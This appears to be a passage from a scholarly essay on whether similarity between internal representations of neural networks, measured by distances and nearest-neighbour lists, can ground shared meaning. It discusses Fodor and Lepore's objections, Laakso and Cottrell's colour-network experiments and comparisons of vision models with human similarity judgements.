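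Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that two people's concepts can be close together only if they are in the same space, with the same dimensions. But deciding whether two people's dimensions mean the same thing is as hard as deciding whether their concepts do. Laakso and Cottrell replied that one can compare distances without matching the dimensions. They measured the distances between all pairs of stimuli in each of two networks and correlated the two sets of distances, which is a form of RSA.

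To test this, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four formats, which stood for the senses of different species. Three formats encoded the light measured at 12 wavelengths. The fourth contained only each sample's number in the file, which happened to be sorted by colour.

With three hidden units, networks trained on any of the light-based formats had very similar distances, with correlations above 0.8. Their correlations with the file-number networks were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, networks with the same format but different sizes had an average correlation of 0.93, although their distances correlated only weakly with those between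 the inputs (0.23 for the light-based format and 0.33 for the file numbers). Networks with different formats had a correlation of only about 0.3, which they attribute mainly to shorter training.

The experiments show that one can compare two spaces without knowing what their dimensions mean. They are weaker evidence that different systems naturally arrive at the same meanings, because all the networks learned the same five labels. If the networks formed tight clusters for the five colours, in roughly the same arrangement, the correlation would be high however they arranged the shades within each colour. Townsend (2023) has since extended the method to test several theories of this kind on networks with varied settings.

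### What identifies the dimensions?

According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to their challenge. They object that the work concerns neural spaces, where each dimension is the activity of one neuron, rather than semantic spaces, where each dimension is a property such as the width of a face's nose. They think the work explains at most how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which leaves open whether these creatures have similar concepts.

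In one of their examples, two people both judge rocks by hardness, colour and weight. The second person also has a dimension for how alive things are, and believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. They agree on every dimension they share, but they hardly have the same concept of a rock.

This is a good objection to matching only the shared dimensions, which is how Fodor and Lepore interpret Churchland. It works less well against a comparison of complete distances. The following ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, leave out colour because it is the same for all three objects:

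| | Hardness | Weight | Aliveness (second person only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Brick | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Turtle | 7 | 4 | 7 |

For the first person, the rock is at distance 1 from the brick and 4.5 from the turtle. For the second, it is at distance 8.1 from the brick and 4.6 from the turtle, so its nearest neighbour is the turtle. Comparing neighbours would therefore reveal the odd belief without labels on the dimensions.

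Other differences are harder to judge. Suppose two people agree about Nebraska, except that only one has heard of Guadalajara and knows how far it is from Nebraska. Fodor and Lepore ask how many such differences two people can have before their concepts stop being similar. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses this as the collateral information problem, which arises because people can have very different histories. Vision models also have different histories, because they learn from different photographs. A similarity score measures how much their arrangements differ, but it doesn't establish how similar the arrangements must be for the models to share a concept.

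People can also weight the same dimensions differently. For example, they may disagree about whether being well read matters more for philosophers or for engineers. Similarly, the later layers of a vision model may weight directions differently from the researcher's distance measure, so an image's nearest neighbours need not be the images the model treats as most similar to it.

Fodor and Lepore's most general point is that things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter which respect that is. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without the tiger, so a neighbour search could easily return one as the nearest neighbour of the other, even though an animal in that landscape would need to notice the tiger.

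Similarity doesn't determine truth either. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state similar to death, but "he is dead" is still false. Suppose a model places a photograph of a swan among photographs of geese. The model may have misrepresented the swan as a goose, or correctly represented it as a large white bird. The photograph's position is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether the model has made an error.

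### Same distances, different subject matter

Even a perfect match between two sets of distances does not determine what the representations refer to. Suppose a layer places a goose and a duck at distance 1 from each other, a bus and a lorry also at distance 1, and each bird at distance 5 from each vehicle. Swapping the goose with the bus and the duck with the lorry changes none of the distances, so someone who knew only the distances could not tell which pair was the birds.

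More detail can remove this ambiguity. If the bus and the lorry were at distance 2, the exchange would no longer fit. With thousands of images and irregular distances, there may be only one way to match the points to the photographs. But this matching assumes that the points stand for photographs. Laakso and Cottrell's file-number networks received no information about light, yet in the first experiment they arranged the samples much as the other networks did. Their representations could stand for colours or for sections of a file, and we cannot tell which from the distances.

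One could reply that a representation is about whatever causes it. Light from a coloured surface produced the measurements that some of the networks received, and light from a goose produced the pixels from which a vision model calculates its representation. Fodor and Lepore report that Churchland gave this kind of answer for the dimensions of his space, and they ask why it should not apply to every concept. If red things give the dimension for redness its meaning, dogs could give the concept of a dog its meaning, and the concept's position in the space would no longer be needed to explain what it means.

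Similarity could still have a role, because a photograph's pixels have many causes, such as the geese, the lawn and the afternoon light. If the representation barely changes when the lawn becomes a pond but changes a lot when the geese become ducks, there is reason to think it represents the geese. On this combined view, causes link the representation to the scene, and similarities help to pick out which part of the scene it represents. Neighbour lists provide evidence only about the similarities.

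Hahn and Chater (1998), in *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined*, argue that Edelman's theory needs a similarity between things in the world that is independent of any observer, and that this notion is ill defined. On their view, what Edelman calls a mapping between the world and a representation is a mapping between two descriptions. For example, a goose is closer to a swan when described by species, but closer to a grey stone when described by colour. Mahaut and Baroni's tests fit this criticism well because they compare neighbour lists with typed names, class labels or measurements of edges and colour. Each comparison therefore shows how well a layer matches one description of the photographs.

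### One point for a whole scene

Most photographs show several things in some relation to one another, but a neighbour search treats each photograph as a single point. Suppose two pictures show the same dog and goose running to the right, but the dog is chasing the goose in one and the goose is chasing the dog in the other. If a layer described each patch separately and the researcher averaged the patch vectors, the two pictures would have nearly the same representation.

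Attention can avoid this loss, because each patch vector can also contain information about the other patches. The average may then differ depending on which animal is chasing the other. But the difference can be too small to affect the neighbours, as in this example with three numbers per picture:

| Picture | Dog | Goose | Who chases | Distance from the first picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog chases goose | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
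| Goose chases dog | 10 | 10 | −1 | 2 |
| Dog chases duck | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The third number encodes the relation perfectly, and a linear probe could recover it, but the first picture's nearest neighbour is still the one with the roles reversed. Comparing two vectors by a single distance can hide relations between objects even when each image's vector preserves them.

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments in which Jagadeesh and Gardner tested whether representations single out the odd one out in a set of images. Both the networks and the brain activity they examined distinguished an image of a different category from the rest, but did not separate natural images from synthetic scrambled ones. People can presumably see whether an image is scrambled, so the brain must hold some information that the similarities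 between these representations do not reveal.

Context can also affect distances. Aminoff and colleagues found that 11 networks represented objects that occur together, such as bicycles and helmets, as more similar than unrelated objects. A helmet may therefore appear near a bicycle in a neighbour list because they share a setting rather than a category.

Fodor and Lepore raise a more basic objection about how meanings combine. "Brown" contributes the same meaning to "brown dog" and "brown cat", which is partly why people can understand endlessly many new phrases. They argue that similarity isn't enough to explain this, because a part of a phrase has to keep the same meaning in every combination, not just a similar one.

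A vision model could have a comparable regularity. Changing a dog from green to brown might move its representation in the same direction and by the same distance as changing a cat from green to brown. If a and b are the brown and green dogs and c and d the brown and green cats, this means that a − b = c − d. The four points then form a parallelogram, which is the case exactly when

$$d_{ab}^2 + d_{cd}^2 + d_{ac}^2 + d_{bd}^2 = d_{ad}^2 + d_{bc}^2 .$$

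Euclidean distances are therefore enough to test whether colour and animal combine in this regular way, but neighbour lists omit them and record only which images are closest. A researcher with the original vectors could run the test directly, although finding a parallelogram for colours and animals would not show that the model also combines relations, such as who chases whom.

### Are human names a fair standard?

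Mahaut and Baroni conclude that iGPT's arrangement of images never matches human meaning well, because neighbouring images share few of the names people give to objects. This could mean that iGPT represents little about what the images show, or that it organises them in a way that object names do not capture. In iGPT, the vodka martini's early neighbours look like scenes from nature, while its late neighbours have smooth backgrounds and include a few containers. Mahaut and Baroni describe this as a failure to extract "the expected semantic information", but smooth backgrounds are useful for predicting the next pixel, which is iGPT's task.

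The suggestion that iGPT organises images by a property no one has named needs its own evidence, because one could say the same about any list of neighbours that looks disordered. Someone would have to describe the property precisely enough to predict the neighbours of new images, and then test whether iGPT uses it. iGPT is also unlikely to lack object information entirely, since linear probes can read classes well from its middle layers.

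Asking people which images are similar avoids the need for names. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers, who saw pictures of three different kinds of object at a time and chose the odd one out. A model's odd one out is the image left after pairing the two with the highest cosine similarity. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. People often disagree, for instance about a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a model that always predicted the most common answer would be right only about 67% of the time.

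Models that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs were hardly any better at this task (a correlation of 0.10). Training objective and data made a large difference, while architecture and size made almost none. The models represented food and animals much as people do, but did worse with connections to sport or royalty, which can link objects that look very different, such as a crown and a throne.

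Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a linear transformation to bring the models' answers closer to the human ones. The transformation substantially improved agreement on new images and on two other collections of human judgements. The models must therefore have represented some of the properties that people use, but those properties had too little effect on distances. The same method could help explain why iGPT's late layers score low. If a transformation greatly improved their scores, the cause would be how the layers weight properties rather than a lack of information.

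The three objects in such a test are usually quite different, whereas the nearest neighbours in a large pool are very similar. Carstensen and colleagues covered more of this range of similarity. They used six collections of 120 images, such as animals or furniture, in which people had rated the similarity of every pair from 0 to 10. They compared the ratings with cosine distances in the last hidden layer of 24 vision models.

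They wanted to know whether the models follow Shepard's law, according to which generalisation from one thing to another falls steeply at small distances and then levels off. A curve of this kind is

$$s(d) = a\,e^{-bd^2} + c,$$

where d is the distance between two images, s is their rated similarity and a, b and c are fitted to the data. After the researchers grouped the pairs by distance and averaged each group, this curve explained 85% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 68% for a straight line. Averaging removes much of the disagreement about individual pairs, so these figures overstate how well a distance predicts a single rating. The shape of the curve also matters little for neighbour lists, which depend only on the order of distances.

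The models did worst on the most similar pairs, which they placed too far apart. Two giraffes, for example, might be farther apart than their human rating would suggest. This is a reason to be cautious about nearest neighbours, but part of the effect may be statistical. Imperfect predictions tend to be too close to the average, so they underestimate the highest ratings even if nothing unusual happens at short distances. A fitted line that explained half the variance would underestimate pairs rated 0.4 above the average by about 0.2. Sorting the errors by the models' distances instead of by the human ratings would be a better check.

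In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) examined all the layers of a convolutional classifier, VGG11. Curves of this kind fitted reliably better than a straight line only in its last four hidden layers. This is evidence about when a model builds meaning, based on human judgements of similarity rather than class labels. They also tried to predict the similarity ratings from the objects' names alone, using a language model's representations of the words. This worked less well than using the vision models, so names are an incomplete standard even for how people see similarity.

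Human similarity may not fit into a single space at all. A cat is similar to a leopard because both are felines, and Fodor and Lepore point out that a leopard is similar to an explosion because both are dangerous. But a cat is nothing like an explosion. With ordinary distances, the cat can be no farther from the explosion than the two shorter distances added together:

$$d(\text{cat},\text{explosion}) \le d(\text{cat},\text{leopard}) + d(\text{leopard},\text{explosion}) .$$

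People get around this by changing the respect in which they compare things. *Metric assumptions are neither necessary nor sufficient to describe similarities* (1998), a reply to Edelman, argues that models without metric distances describe human judgements better. The odd-one-out task may be less affected. A method that gives each object a fixed list of numbers, fitted to people's answers, predicted 64% of those answers correctly, close to the limit of 67%.

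Neighbourhood evidence can therefore support claims about timing, provided that a study states whose categories or judgements it uses. It can show, for example, that DINOv2 places geese near other geese in its second-to-last layer. Such evidence narrows the possible accounts of the process but does not identify the operations involved. To show that the layer represents these birds as geese, researchers would also need to know which feature of the photographs its response depends on, what the model does with that response and what would count as a mistake.
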